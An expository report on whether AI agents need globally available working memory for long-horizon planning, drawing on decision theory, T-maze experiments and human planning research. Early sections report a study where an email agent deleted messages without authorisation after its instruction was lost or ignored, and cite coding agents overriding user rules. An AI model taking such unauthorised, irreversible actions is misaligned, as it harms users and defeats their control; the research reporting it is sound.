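# Whether long-horizon planning in AI agents needs globally available working memory

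## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, and some work for hours and take hundreds or thousands of actions on one task. In runs that long, information from near the start has to affect decisions near the end. Psychologists explain much of this ability in people through working memory, a limited store of information that people can readily use and change during the current task. It is an open question whether an artificial agent also needs working memory, and whether that memory has to be globally available, meaning that any process in the system that needs an item can read it. An agent might instead rely on state that one component keeps to itself, written notes, marks it leaves in its environment, or a policy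 its makers computed beforehand, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes, and anything it remembers, to an action.

### A rule that has to last 400 steps

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a payment service to a new database library and tells it never to change `schema.sql`, because another team's software reads that file. After the agent has worked through the code for 400 steps, a test fails, and the shortest fix is to change one line in `schema.sql`.

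"Does the agent remember the rule?" is too coarse a question here, because it runs together four conditions:

- The system *stores* the rule if a record of it exists anywhere, even in a log file that nothing will ever open again.
- The agent has *access* to the rule if the text is in front of the model when it chooses the next action, or if some step the agent can take would bring it back.
- The agent *uses* the rule if the rule makes a difference to the action: without it the agent would have edited the file, and with it the agent looks for another fix. An agent that leaves the file alone because the one-line fix never came up has not used anything.
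- The agent *plans with* the rule if the rule shapes choices well before the moment it applies. At step 20, say, the agent compares two designs, sees that one of them will probably force a schema change later, and takes the other.

In real systems, some of these conditions can hold without the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a closely similar case with email in place of code. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), the software replaced it with a summary, a step known as compaction. A scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but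 deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and had omitted it in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions.

When the researchers restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions out of 100. That is access without use. The counts also imply something in the other direction: in 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule, the agent deleted nothing anyway. So good behaviour at step 400 is weak evidence that an agent remembered anything. (The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five phrasings of "continue", so they are probably less independent than the round number suggests.)

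An agent can fail to follow a rule for more than one reason, even when the rule is available to it. *ContextCov* (2026), which studies the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents, distinguishes omission, where the model does not attend to the relevant rule while generating, from override, where it favours a common code pattern or quick completion of the task over the rule. The distinction is based on one production instruction file and some probing conversations with an agent, so it does not show how common each failure is. The 13 sessions above therefore have at least two possible explanations, only one of which concerns memory.

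### How a language-model agent runs

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (dozens in a large model). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and there is one for each token position.

Part of each layer works on a single position at a time. The other part, attention, moves information between positions, and it is the defining component of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. For the token at position $t$, the layer computes a query vector $q_t$. For every position $j$ up to $t$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. How well the query matches each key determines how much of the corresponding value flows into position $t$:

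$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{tj}$ are positive and sum to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. A layer runs many of these lookups in parallel, each with its own learned way of forming queries and keys.

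After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run of the model, ending with these probabilities, is a forward pass. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text that the model can attend to in a pass is its context window, which has a maximum length.

In the standard design, any position can read from any earlier position in the window, so a rule near the top is as reachable from the hundred-thousandth token as from the hundredth. But not every intermediate result is available to every later computation, because attention works layer by layer. Layer 10 at a later position reads what earlier positions held on entry to layer 10. If the model first works something out at layer 60, layer 10 cannot use it at later positions unless the model has written it out as a token,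 which then goes through the whole stack.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around it that turns text into action. It sends the model the current context, reads the reply, executes whatever the reply asks for (open this file, run these tests), adds the output to the context and goes round again. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the choice of action at step $t$ as

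$$a_t=\pi(o_t,\,m_t,\,\mathcal Q),\qquad m_t=R(\mathcal M_t,\,o_t,\,\mathcal Q)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ the current observation, $\mathcal Q$ the task as the user specified it, $\mathcal M_t$ everything in the agent's memory, and $m_t$ the part that a retrieval step $R$ brings back for this decision. After acting, the agent may extract something new for the memory, and may merge, correct or discard what is already there. None of this has to happen at every step. Some agents retrieve once at the start and never again.

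In the case of the protected file, $o_{400}$ is the failing test and the rule is part of $\mathcal Q$. The notation treats $\mathcal Q$ as fixed and always present, which would make the rule an input to every decision. Real harnesses do not guarantee this, because the user's first message is ordinary text in the context window and compaction can rewrite it. The inbox agent lost its instruction this way. This problem could plausibly arise within 400 steps. Wang and colleagues also collected real coding runs, chosen to be around 100,000 tokens long, which averaged about 230 turns. At that rate, 400 turns would take roughly 180,000 tokens, too many for a 128,000-token window.

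The harness can also hold state. The one in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) records which files the agent has read in full during the session and rejects attempts to overwrite an existing file that the agent has not fully read. A similar check could refuse every write to `schema.sql`. The agent would then comply at step 400 even if the rule were absent from the model's context. The check would not help at step 20, when the agent is choosing between designs and has not yet tried to write to the file.

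### Working memory and attention

Multiplying 47 by 6 in the head means holding on to 240 while working out 42. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses mental calculation, the standard example of working memory, to contrast it with long-term memory. Working memory holds a few items for seconds or minutes and loses them quickly when attention goes elsewhere, while long-term memory holds vast amounts for up to a lifetime. Theories differ on how working memory works, but Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory and Attention*, finds broad agreement that the term refers to the mechanisms that keep the representations a task most needs at the moment available for processing. *We Need a Taxonomy of Working Memory* includes among these representations abstract goals that shape a whole episode and task rules that hold in a given context, as well as concrete sensory content. For the coding agent,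 these correspond to the migration, the rule about `schema.sql`, and the error message it has just seen.

The rest of this report depends partly on whether the definition of working memory includes a capacity limit. Nelson Cowan, whose generic definition is widely used, wrote in the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* that he had not meant it to imply any limit on capacity or time. For agents, it is sensible to include a capacity limit, because without one an agent could hold its entire history in working memory and would never have to choose what to keep.

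The other is whether working memory has to be inside the system. Miller, Galanter and Pribram coined the term in 1960 for the quick-access memory people use while carrying out a plan, and they allowed that it might be on a sheet of paper (Beaman 2010, *Working Memory and Working Attention*). *Working memory is as working memory does* (2024) defends a related view, that many different mechanisms can realise working memory so long as they maintain or manipulate information for the task. This view is helpful for studying machines, because we can ask whether planning needs working memory without first finding a brain-like buffer in a transformer. But if every file an agent might reopen counted as working memory, every agent with a disk would have it, and there would be nothing left to investigate. A more useful criterion is whether the information is ready to use. A note on disk is external memory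 because it must first be retrieved, while the same note in the context window is at least a candidate for working memory. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in about this sense, for what governs which information enters and stays in the active context. The residual stream is another candidate, within a single forward pass.

"Attention" is the word most likely to mislead, because it has two meanings in psychology and a third in machine learning. Oberauer separates theories that treat attention as a limited resource, which people divide among the things they are doing, from theories that treat it as selection, a mechanism that gives some information priority over the rest. Attention in a transformer is the weighted lookup in the formula above. It resembles selection, since more weight on one token means less on others. It is much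 less like a limited resource, because the model computes a weight for every token in reach, in many parallel lookups, at every layer of every pass, and a token that gets almost no weight for 50,000 positions stays unchanged until the harness removes it.

### Planning, execution and three kinds of "long"

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions by comparing their distant consequences, and keeping or revising that choice over many steps. Executing a plan means carrying out steps already chosen. An agent that works down a 400-item checklist executes for a long time and may never plan. Executing the checklist requires remembering the current item and its place in the list, while planning requires remembering options the agent may never take and comparing where they lead.

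Some evidence suggests that brains also treat making a plan and carrying it out differently. *Real World Problem-Solving* cites work on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle that links building the plan to the right prefrontal cortex and supervising its execution to the left. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* models planning with a fixed slot for each step in the sequence. It conjectures that during execution the contents shift along the slots, so that the current step is always in the same slot and one readout mechanism is enough. The model covers only planning, but recordings from other experiments fit the conjecture.

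The word "long" is also ambiguous. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the field uses "long horizon", "long context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably. A task has a long horizon if it takes many sequential decisions, though some researchers instead measure the horizon by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model has a long context if it can attend to many tokens in one forward pass. A whole system has long-term memory if information available at one step or session is still available at a much later one. These properties vary independently. An agent can get through a long task on a short context if its harness summarises aggressively, and a model with a very large context window effectively has no long-term memory if each session starts blank. A larger window therefore does not by itself establish anything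 about planning.

### Three senses of "needed"

The claim that agents *need* globally available working memory could mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

*Needed in principle* means that no system could do the task without globally available working memory. Beaman offers the hierarchy of abstract machines in computer science as a model for such claims. In that hierarchy, the memory available to a machine determines which computations it can perform. For example, a machine with a fixed number of states cannot check whether brackets balance in strings of arbitrary length, however fast it runs. A claim of this kind needs a proof, and a single working counterexample refutes it.

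Globally available working memory is *needed within realistic limits* if no system with feasible time and storage could do without it. In principle, a table could list the right next action for every possible history. An agent with such a table would only have to log what happened and look up the entry, without planning at the time or combining one item with another. But if each step could produce ten different observations, there would be $10^{400}$ histories of 400 steps, far too many to store. The logical possibility of such a table is therefore little evidence about any agent that could exist.

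*Needed by present systems* means that the agents people build today fail without globally available working memory. Researchers test this by removing or disabling a component (an ablation) and seeing what the agent can no longer do. Such experiments can establish what one agent needs without showing what a different design would need. The inbox agent began deleting emails after compaction removed its rule, which showed that it had depended on having the rule in its context. An agent whose harness blocked deletions would not have deleted the emails, even after the same compaction.

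### The argument

The case for the need runs as follows.

1. Acting well over a long horizon requires carrying information forward.
2. Planning requires that information in a form ready for use, not merely archived.
3. Which process will need a given item cannot be known in advance, so any process must be able to read it.
4. Therefore long-horizon planning needs globally available working memory.

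Hu and colleagues start from the observation behind premise 1, that what an agent sees at a given moment is often not enough to act on. An agent looking at a failing test, for example, can't tell from it that another team depends on `schema.sql`. The premise doesn't specify what form the missing information takes or where it is stored. The information could be the developer's sentence word for word, or something more processed, such as a belief state (a probability distribution over the possible present states of the world, given everything observed so far). If the agent sets the file to read-only at step 1, the environment holds the rule from then on, and a defender of the argument has to settle, among other things, whether that counts as the agent carrying it forward.

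Premise 2 draws on a common view of planning in neuroscience. *The prefrontal cortex* treats planning as a large function that breaks down into more elementary operations, many of which are the working-memory operations of maintaining and manipulating mental representations. Its example is the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the player must get from one arrangement to another in a set number of moves. To see that a move now will block a better one later, the player has to hold in mind an arrangement that is not on the table and change it. By the same reasoning, an agent that compares two designs at step 20 needs the rule at hand during the comparison, not just recorded in a log. On a rival account, the agent fetches notes when it needs them, but that account has to explain what prompts the agent to look.

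Premise 3 takes the argument from memory to *global* memory. Over the 400 steps, the rule about `schema.sql` might matter when the agent weighs designs, when it fixes the test, and when it runs a migration command that regenerates the file as a side effect. The developer who wrote the rule was probably not thinking of any of these situations. If a designer could list them all in advance, a fixed connection from the rule to each would be enough, and the store could stay local. According to premise 3, nobody can make that list for open-ended work. The argument is closest here to the global workspace of cognitive science, a shared, limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes.

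The conclusion can be no stronger than the weakest sense of "needed" in the premises. Someone who accepts premise 1 in principle, premise 2 under realistic limits, and premise 3 as a description of how present agents are built can draw a conclusion only about present agents. The step to (4) also assumes that the items any process can read sit in a common store, but a system could in theory give each process its own copy and keep the copies in sync.

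## When acting over a long horizon requires memory

Premise 1, that acting well over a long horizon requires carrying information forward, is false as a general claim. An agent that can see everything relevant each time it makes a choice can act perfectly for a million steps without remembering anything. The coding agent in the `schema.sql` example cannot see everything relevant when it chooses. The theory of sequential decisions distinguishes these two cases precisely and provides a way to measure how much memory a task needs.

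### When the present state is enough

The simplest model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a function $R(s,a)$ for the expected immediate reward. The agent always sees the current state. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and this independence from everything earlier is the Markov property. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The best achievable value of a state then satisfies

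$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The term $V^*(s')$ accounts for distant consequences because it includes expected rewards over the whole future. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the past, so the best action depends only on the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that one fixed rule mapping states to actions is optimal from every starting state, however long the agent runs.

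A deadline can also make memory necessary. When an agent has a fixed number of steps, its best action usually depends on how many are left, because on the last step it has no reason to do anything whose benefit would come later. If the agent can observe how many steps are left, it still needs no memory, but otherwise it has to remember a count.

In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) define the memory length of a policy as the smallest $n$ such that its actions depend only on the last $n$ observations and the actions between them. They prove that some optimal policy has a memory length no greater than the span of history needed to predict the next reward and the next observation. In an MDP, that span is at most one step, however long the task lasts.

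An agent that follows such a rule acts well over a long horizon, but it doesn't plan in the sense used here, because it never compares distant consequences while it runs. Some other person or process made those comparisons when computing $V^*$.

### The belief state

Most agents see only part of the state. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. The robot may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A rule that maps its latest observation to an action would make it do the same thing in every place that looks the same. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this situation by adding to a Markov decision process a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, which gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has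 led to state $s'$. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is a standard starting point for work on the problem.

The agent in a POMDP could keep its entire history and choose on the basis of all of it. It doesn't have to, because it can keep a belief state $b$ instead, which assigns each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

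$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state $s'$. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ raises the probability of states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with four cells in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells starts with the belief (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). If it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second such move, it is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent is now fairly confident that it is in the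 easternmost cell, even though every cell it has seen looked the same.

The belief state is a sufficient summary of the past for two reasons. The agent can update it using only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, without going back to earlier records. The belief also fixes the probability of every future observation and reward under any course of action, so the agent would gain nothing by distinguishing between two histories that lead to the same belief. In effect, the belief becomes the state of a new MDP, so the result above applies and the agent needs to remember only the belief.

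This holds only if $T$ and $O$ are correct. An agent that may later discover its model of the world was wrong has a reason to keep raw records, since it may want to reinterpret them.

Memory in this sense does not have to grow with the horizon. Suppose the coding agent's state includes whether another team depends on `schema.sql`. The developer's message at the start raises the agent's probability that the team does to nearly one. If the next 400 observations are equally likely whether or not the team depends on the file, they leave that probability unchanged. But the full belief can be enormous, because it assigns a probability to every state, and 30 yes-or-no facts give $2^{30}$ states, about 1.07 billion. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller therefore treat exact belief states as intractable for large problems, and cite work showing that an approximate belief often stays fairly close to the true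 one. A language agent can write an approximate belief as text.

Often the agent can also get by with much less than a belief. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the other costs 100. Listening costs 1 and points to the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again and the game goes on indefinitely. The optimal policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two, then open the other door. The agent only has to store the running difference, which takes five values. When listening is right just 65% of the time, the lead has to reach five, and the difference takes eleven values. Both games have an unlimited horizon, so what increased the memory requirement was noise in the observations. (Kaelbling and colleagues add that the size of the problem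 puts no known limit on how much memory its optimal policy may need.)

Premise 1 therefore holds only when the present observation leaves out something about the past that affects which action is best. Open-ended work almost always meets this condition. But the agent in this theory has just two components, one that updates the belief and one that maps it to an action, so only those two use what the agent carries forward. The argument so far doesn't show that the agent needs a store that many processes can use.

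### The T-maze

The T-maze, which AI researchers adopted from neuroscience, is the standard simple example of the problem. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether the reward is in the left or right arm of a distant junction. The corridor and the junction look the same in both cases.

An agent without memory can't beat chance. If it turns left at the junction with probability $p$, its success rate is $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ for every $p$, because the reward is on the left half the time. An agent that remembers one bit, left or right, succeeds every time. It can see when it has reached the junction, so it doesn't need to store how far it has walked, and one bit is enough for a corridor of any length. The agent in *ELMUR* (2025), which trained on short contexts, succeeded in all trials on corridors of up to a million steps.

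*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a version of the T-maze in which the agent observes the cue at every step. The horizon is the same, but the agent no longer needs to remember the cue, because a rule that uses only the current observation is optimal.

Conversely, a shorter task can need more memory. In the associative T-maze of *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026), the agent first sees a list of up to eight symbols, each paired with left or right. At the junction it sees one of the symbols and has to turn in the direction paired with it. With eight pairs, the episode lasts only 27 steps, but the agent has to hold eight bits because it cannot know which symbol will come up. The trained agent succeeded more than 99% of the time with two, four and eight pairs. So a 27-step task can require eight times as much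 memory as a million-step one. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their memory length does not capture this difference, since it measures only how far back the relevant observation lies.

Unreliable memory changes how an agent acts long before it reaches the decision that depends on that memory. *More Than Irrational* (2025) simulates a T-maze in which the agent has to make a detour to see a cue showing which arm is correct. With perfect memory, it looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it learns to look for longer, and with a 70% chance, it learns to go back and check again. With no memory, it skips the cue and guesses. Going back to look partly substitutes for memory but takes extra steps. The no-memory case seems to me the most telling for planning, because an agent has no reason to gather information it can't retain.

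### Marks left in the environment

Now suppose the agent can drop a pebble on either side of the corridor's mouth and still see it from the junction. At the start, with the cue in view, the agent drops the pebble on the side of the reward. At the junction, it turns towards the pebble. Both choices depend only on the current observation, so an agent without internal memory now succeeds every time.

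Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of such marks. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner guarantees that the reader once saw that page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation. They also connect the idea to stigmergy, the coordination of behaviour through traces in the environment, as when ants follow a pheromone trail to food.

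Their experiments show that marks in the environment can reduce the number of weights an agent needs, but they give only limited evidence that the marks serve as memory. Simple learning agents searched for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. An agent with 16 learned weights per action and the shortest path in view collected more reward than an agent with 64 weights and no path. But these agents respond only to the current observation, and "capacity" here means the number of weights. The path made the policy easier to represent, but the researchers had drawn in the solution, so the path did not preserve anything the agent had once known. In the experiment closest to the pebble, the agent's own fading trail appeared on the grid. The trail raised total reward at nearly every capacity, but the agents clearly met the formal test for externalised memory at only one.

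Agents can also store information in their own behaviour. In *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a maze with a cue near the start, but let them attend to only the last three or five steps. Some agents solved the maze even though the cue was no longer among those steps when they needed it. One waited for a different number of steps depending on the cue, so its arrival time encoded the answer. Another, whose network had no information about time, kept turning to the right and back for one cue but not the other, and inferred the cue from its last few observations. The T-maze of Ni and colleagues rules out the waiting strategy, because an agent that waits even one step runs out of time before it reaches the goal.

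For the purposes of premise 1, the environment does serve as the agent's memory in these cases. Information from the start still has to reach the junction, and the pebble carries it. If someone removes the pebble while the agent is in the corridor, the success rate falls back to one half. The pebble example refutes the stronger claim that the information has to travel inside the agent.

However, the pebble is a poor model of *global* memory. It works because the agent knows at the start where the information will matter and can leave the mark there. A read-only flag on `schema.sql` has the same limit, since it does not help the agent choose a design at step 20. If the agent cannot predict where it will need an item, it has to put the mark somewhere it will always look, and such a mark begins to resemble a general working memory outside the agent.

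### Memory for working out the plan

So far we have taken the plan as given. Computing it also takes memory, even when the agent sees the whole state and needs no memory to carry it out.

Suppose every position in a puzzle allows three moves and the shortest solution takes 12. Breadth-first search examines all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so on, storing each layer to generate the next. The last layer has $3^{12}=531{,}441$ positions. Depth-first search follows a single line of moves to a set depth, then backs up and tries the next, so it stores little more than the current line. Richard Korf's 1985 analysis of iterative deepening showed that repeated depth-first searches can keep memory use this low and still find a shortest solution first. The program searches to depth 1, then starts again and searches to depth 2, then depth 3, and so on.

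The saving costs time, since each round repeats the work of the earlier ones. Over a full search to depth 12, iterative deepening generates about 1.2 million positions against roughly 800,000 for breadth-first search. That is 50% more work in exchange for storing a dozen moves instead of half a million positions. (The bargain is worse when many routes lead to the same position, because a search that keeps only its current line can't recognise places it has already explored.)

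The program needs some memory even here. It has to store the sequence of moves it is considering and the alternatives it has tried, because neither is visible in the puzzle. This supports a modest version of premise 2, in which a planner that searches needs some information in a form it can use and change, but the amount can be tiny and is needed only during the search. An agent that sees the full state could plan afresh before every move, discard everything afterwards and still act well indefinitely.

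### Compiling the plan in advance

A designer might avoid even this memory by doing all the search beforehand. In the late 1980s several researchers built or defended agents on roughly that principle. Marcel Schoppers proposed universal plans, which *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes as functions from states to actions. The agent looks up the action for its current state, takes it, and repeats the process. Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game by reacting quickly to its surroundings, and Rodney Brooks built control systems out of reactive units. If agents like these can handle long tasks, then planning at run time with working memory is only one way to get good behaviour.

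The best-known reply concerns the size of the plan. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg considered an agent with $n$ independent yes-or-no sensors whose readings together determine the right action. The plan has to cover all $2^n$ situations. With 30 sensors, a table needs about 1.07 billion entries, and each further sensor doubles that number.

A plan need not be a literal table, so Ginsberg extended the argument to electronic circuits. With $n$ sensors and $a$ possible actions, each of which may be on or off, there are $(2^a)^{2^n}$ universal plans. At most $16^g(g+n)^{2g+a}$ circuits have $g$ gates, because each gate is one of 16 types and each input comes from one of $g+n$ sources. When there are far more plans than small circuits, most plans cannot be implemented by a small circuit. Ginsberg puts the required number of gates on the order of $2^n$, which is too high. For 30 sensors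 and one action, $2^n$ is about 1 billion, but his inequality gives about 20 million gates. The argument still holds because the required number nearly doubles with each added sensor.

The count shows that most policies are large, but it covers all possible functions from situations to actions, including ones that look like random noise. It doesn't show that the policy for any particular useful task is large. Schoppers's defence was largely that real planning problems have structure. Ginsberg had offered a test case, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with more than 9! (362,880) arrangements to cover. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a program in the style of Pengi that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. *AI Magazine* published both replies alongside Ginsberg's article and his rejoinder in Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989).

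Ginsberg had anticipated part of this, noting that Nils Nilsson had already solved the fruitcake problem with a universal plan, but with sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move first. Much of the planning therefore happens in the sensors, so whether a reactive agent has avoided working memory depends partly on what happens in its perception. Blockhead's success shows that one supposedly infeasible task was feasible, but not how far the method extends.

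By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than the titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that a designer can prepare an agent for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and even the vaguely likely ones, but he denied that anyone could prepare it for everything. In his example, a baby keeps moving the blocks that someone is trying to stack. The person might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it is. Unless an agent can work out what to do on the spot in cases nobody prepared it for, its abilities will be permanently limited.

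Compiled plans also don't remove the need for memory under partial observability. Ginsberg's argument and Schoppers's proposal both assume that the sensors reveal enough to choose the action. In the T-maze they don't, so no table indexed by the current observation, however large, can succeed more than half the time. The designer would have to index the table by histories or beliefs, or compile a policy with internal memory, such as the running difference in the tiger problem. Within size limits, compilation can therefore replace the memory used to work out a plan, but not the memory needed to act.

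### Remembering a cue and learning to look for it

An agent with good enough memory can still fail at the junction because it never learned to go and see the cue. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, this is a credit assignment problem, because the agent must work out which earlier actions deserve credit for a much later reward.

Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes to tell the problems apart. In the passive maze, the agent starts at the cue and always sees it. In the active maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start, away from the junction. Stepping left earns nothing until the end of the episode, when having seen the cue lets the agent choose the correct arm. The two mazes require almost the same memory, but only the active one requires the agent to connect its first action with a reward hundreds of steps later.

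The experiments compared small transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a state of fixed size from step to step. In the passive maze, transformers consistently succeeded when the cue was up to 1,500 steps in the past, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. Memory can't explain the transformers' failure, since the same design had remembered a cue six times as far back. Their rewards showed that they reached the junction, so they hadn't failed to explore the corridor either. The LSTM result is harder to interpret because those networks were already struggling to remember at that length.

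These results are from 2023 and concern small networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about what a current language model can do. The transformers' memory advantage over LSTMs was also smaller outside the corridor task. In a task with images, where the agent had to remember a colour, transformers did only slightly better on long episodes, and both stayed close to the one-third success rate of an agent without memory.

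Later work has corrected the finding about memory more than the one about credit assignment. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an endless T-maze, a chain of corridors in which the agent has to replace an old cue with a new one. An LSTM agent succeeded completely in most of the tasks, while a transformer agent failed wherever the task clearly required rewriting its memory. The transformers' lead in the passive maze was therefore in retaining one cue, and an agent on a long project also has to discard outdated information.

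*Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) accepts the negative result on credit assignment and reports that transformers do better when the training data mark which earlier moments a decision depends on. *Memo* (2025) uses "credit assignment" in a different sense, so it doesn't contradict that result when it argues that attention makes credit assignment more efficient than repeated summarising does. In a transformer, the training signal from a late step can reach an early memory directly instead of passing through every summary in between. That helps the network learn what to keep from observations it has already made, but it doesn't teach the agent which earlier action, such as turning left at the start, would have led to an observation worth keeping.

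In October 2026, Strauss and colleagues still treated that second problem as open. They propose crediting looking with how much the observation improves later decisions, and they prove that this credit never overstates the value of looking when the quantities are exact. They have not yet implemented the method. Until something like it works, an agent's failure to use early information late in a task could mean either that it forgot the information or that it never learned the information was worth getting.

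## What working memory and attention do in human planning

Human planning is the obvious place to test premise 2, that planning requires information in a form ready for use, because psychologists have measured and overloaded people's working memory for decades and have studied patients who lost part of it. Much of this work uses the Tower of London puzzle, which is small enough that we can list everything the player must track.

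### One problem, move by move

The standard version has three coloured balls and three pegs. The left peg holds up to three balls, the middle peg two and the right peg one. The player moves one ball at a time, always taking the top ball from a peg. Suppose all three balls start on the left peg, with green at the bottom, blue above it and red on top. The target has red on top of blue on the middle peg, and green on the right peg. The shortest solution takes four moves: red to the right peg, blue to the middle peg, red onto blue, and green to the right peg.

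The player needs little memory to hold the goal here, because the target usually stays in view. The player only has to remember what isn't displayed, mainly the rules and the instruction to use as few moves as possible. Attention selects the fact that blue belongs underneath red, because this part of the target constrains everything else.

That constraint produces subgoals that must be completed in order. Red has to come off blue, blue has to reach the middle peg before red goes there, and green can't move until red has left the right peg. Working memory holds this sequence, and attention selects the subgoal to work on now.

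The player then tries the moves in imagination. After two imagined moves, red is on the right peg and blue is on the middle one, but all three real balls are still stacked on the left. The player has to hold the imagined position in memory and attend more to it than to the visible one.

At the start only red is free to move, and it can go to either empty peg. To compare the options, the player works through one sequence of moves, remembers its length, then returns attention to the starting position and works through the other. Moving red to the middle first takes at least five moves in total, because red has to come off again so that blue can go underneath.

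Moving red to the middle peg first is tempting because red belongs there and the move makes the board look more like the target. To resist it, the player has to remember why blue goes first and attend more to that reason than to the visible match. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes a proposal that resisting such responses depends heavily on keeping the goal active, because a more automatic response takes over when the goal is inactive.

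Now suppose the phone rings after the first move. When the player comes back, the board shows that red is on the right peg but not why it is there, and green has to end up on that peg. If the player remembers the plan, they turn straight to blue. Otherwise, they can treat the current position as a new problem and solve it in three moves.

The player can see the actual position on the table and the target on the display, and can replan after losing their place in the plan. But if the player has nothing to write on, the imagined positions and the results of rejected lines exist only in the player's head, so the case for premise 2 is strongest for those two.

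### Patients, and healthy people doing two things at once

In *Specific impairments of planning* (1982), Shallice introduced the Tower of London as a test for people with brain damage. Patients with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere did worst. Adrian Owen and colleagues followed up in 1990 by giving frontal-lobe patients a similar test that also timed their thinking.

*Dopamine dependent frontostriatal planning deficits in early Parkinson's disease* (Owen, 1995) compares several groups, including patients with frontal lobe damage. These patients were less accurate than healthy controls on the Tower of London and did worse on a test of spatial working memory. They took a normal amount of time before the first move but longer than normal over the later ones. They may have started without a complete plan, or made one and forgotten it partway through.

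One result from the same comparison is a problem for premise 2. Medicated patients with mild Parkinson's disease made more errors than normal on the spatial working-memory test, but their accuracy on the Tower of London was normal. Patients with severe symptoms were impaired on both. The mild patients were slow to make the first move, so they may have compensated with extra thinking time. The puzzle may also be too easy to expose a mild deficit. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* similarly argues that the Tower of London is too simple to reveal the strategies people use when they can't search every option.

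Brain damage rarely affects only one function. Owen's frontal patients also had trouble shifting attention from one feature of a stimulus to another, which alone could make it harder to switch between two lines of play. Dual-task experiments partly avoid this problem by giving healthy people a second task that occupies one component of working memory. If they get worse at the main task, that task probably uses the same component. *Short-Term Memory Maintenance of Object Locations during Active Navigation* explains this logic starting from Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch's model, in which a central executive controls two stores, the phonological loop for verbal material and the visuo-spatial sketchpad for shapes and places.

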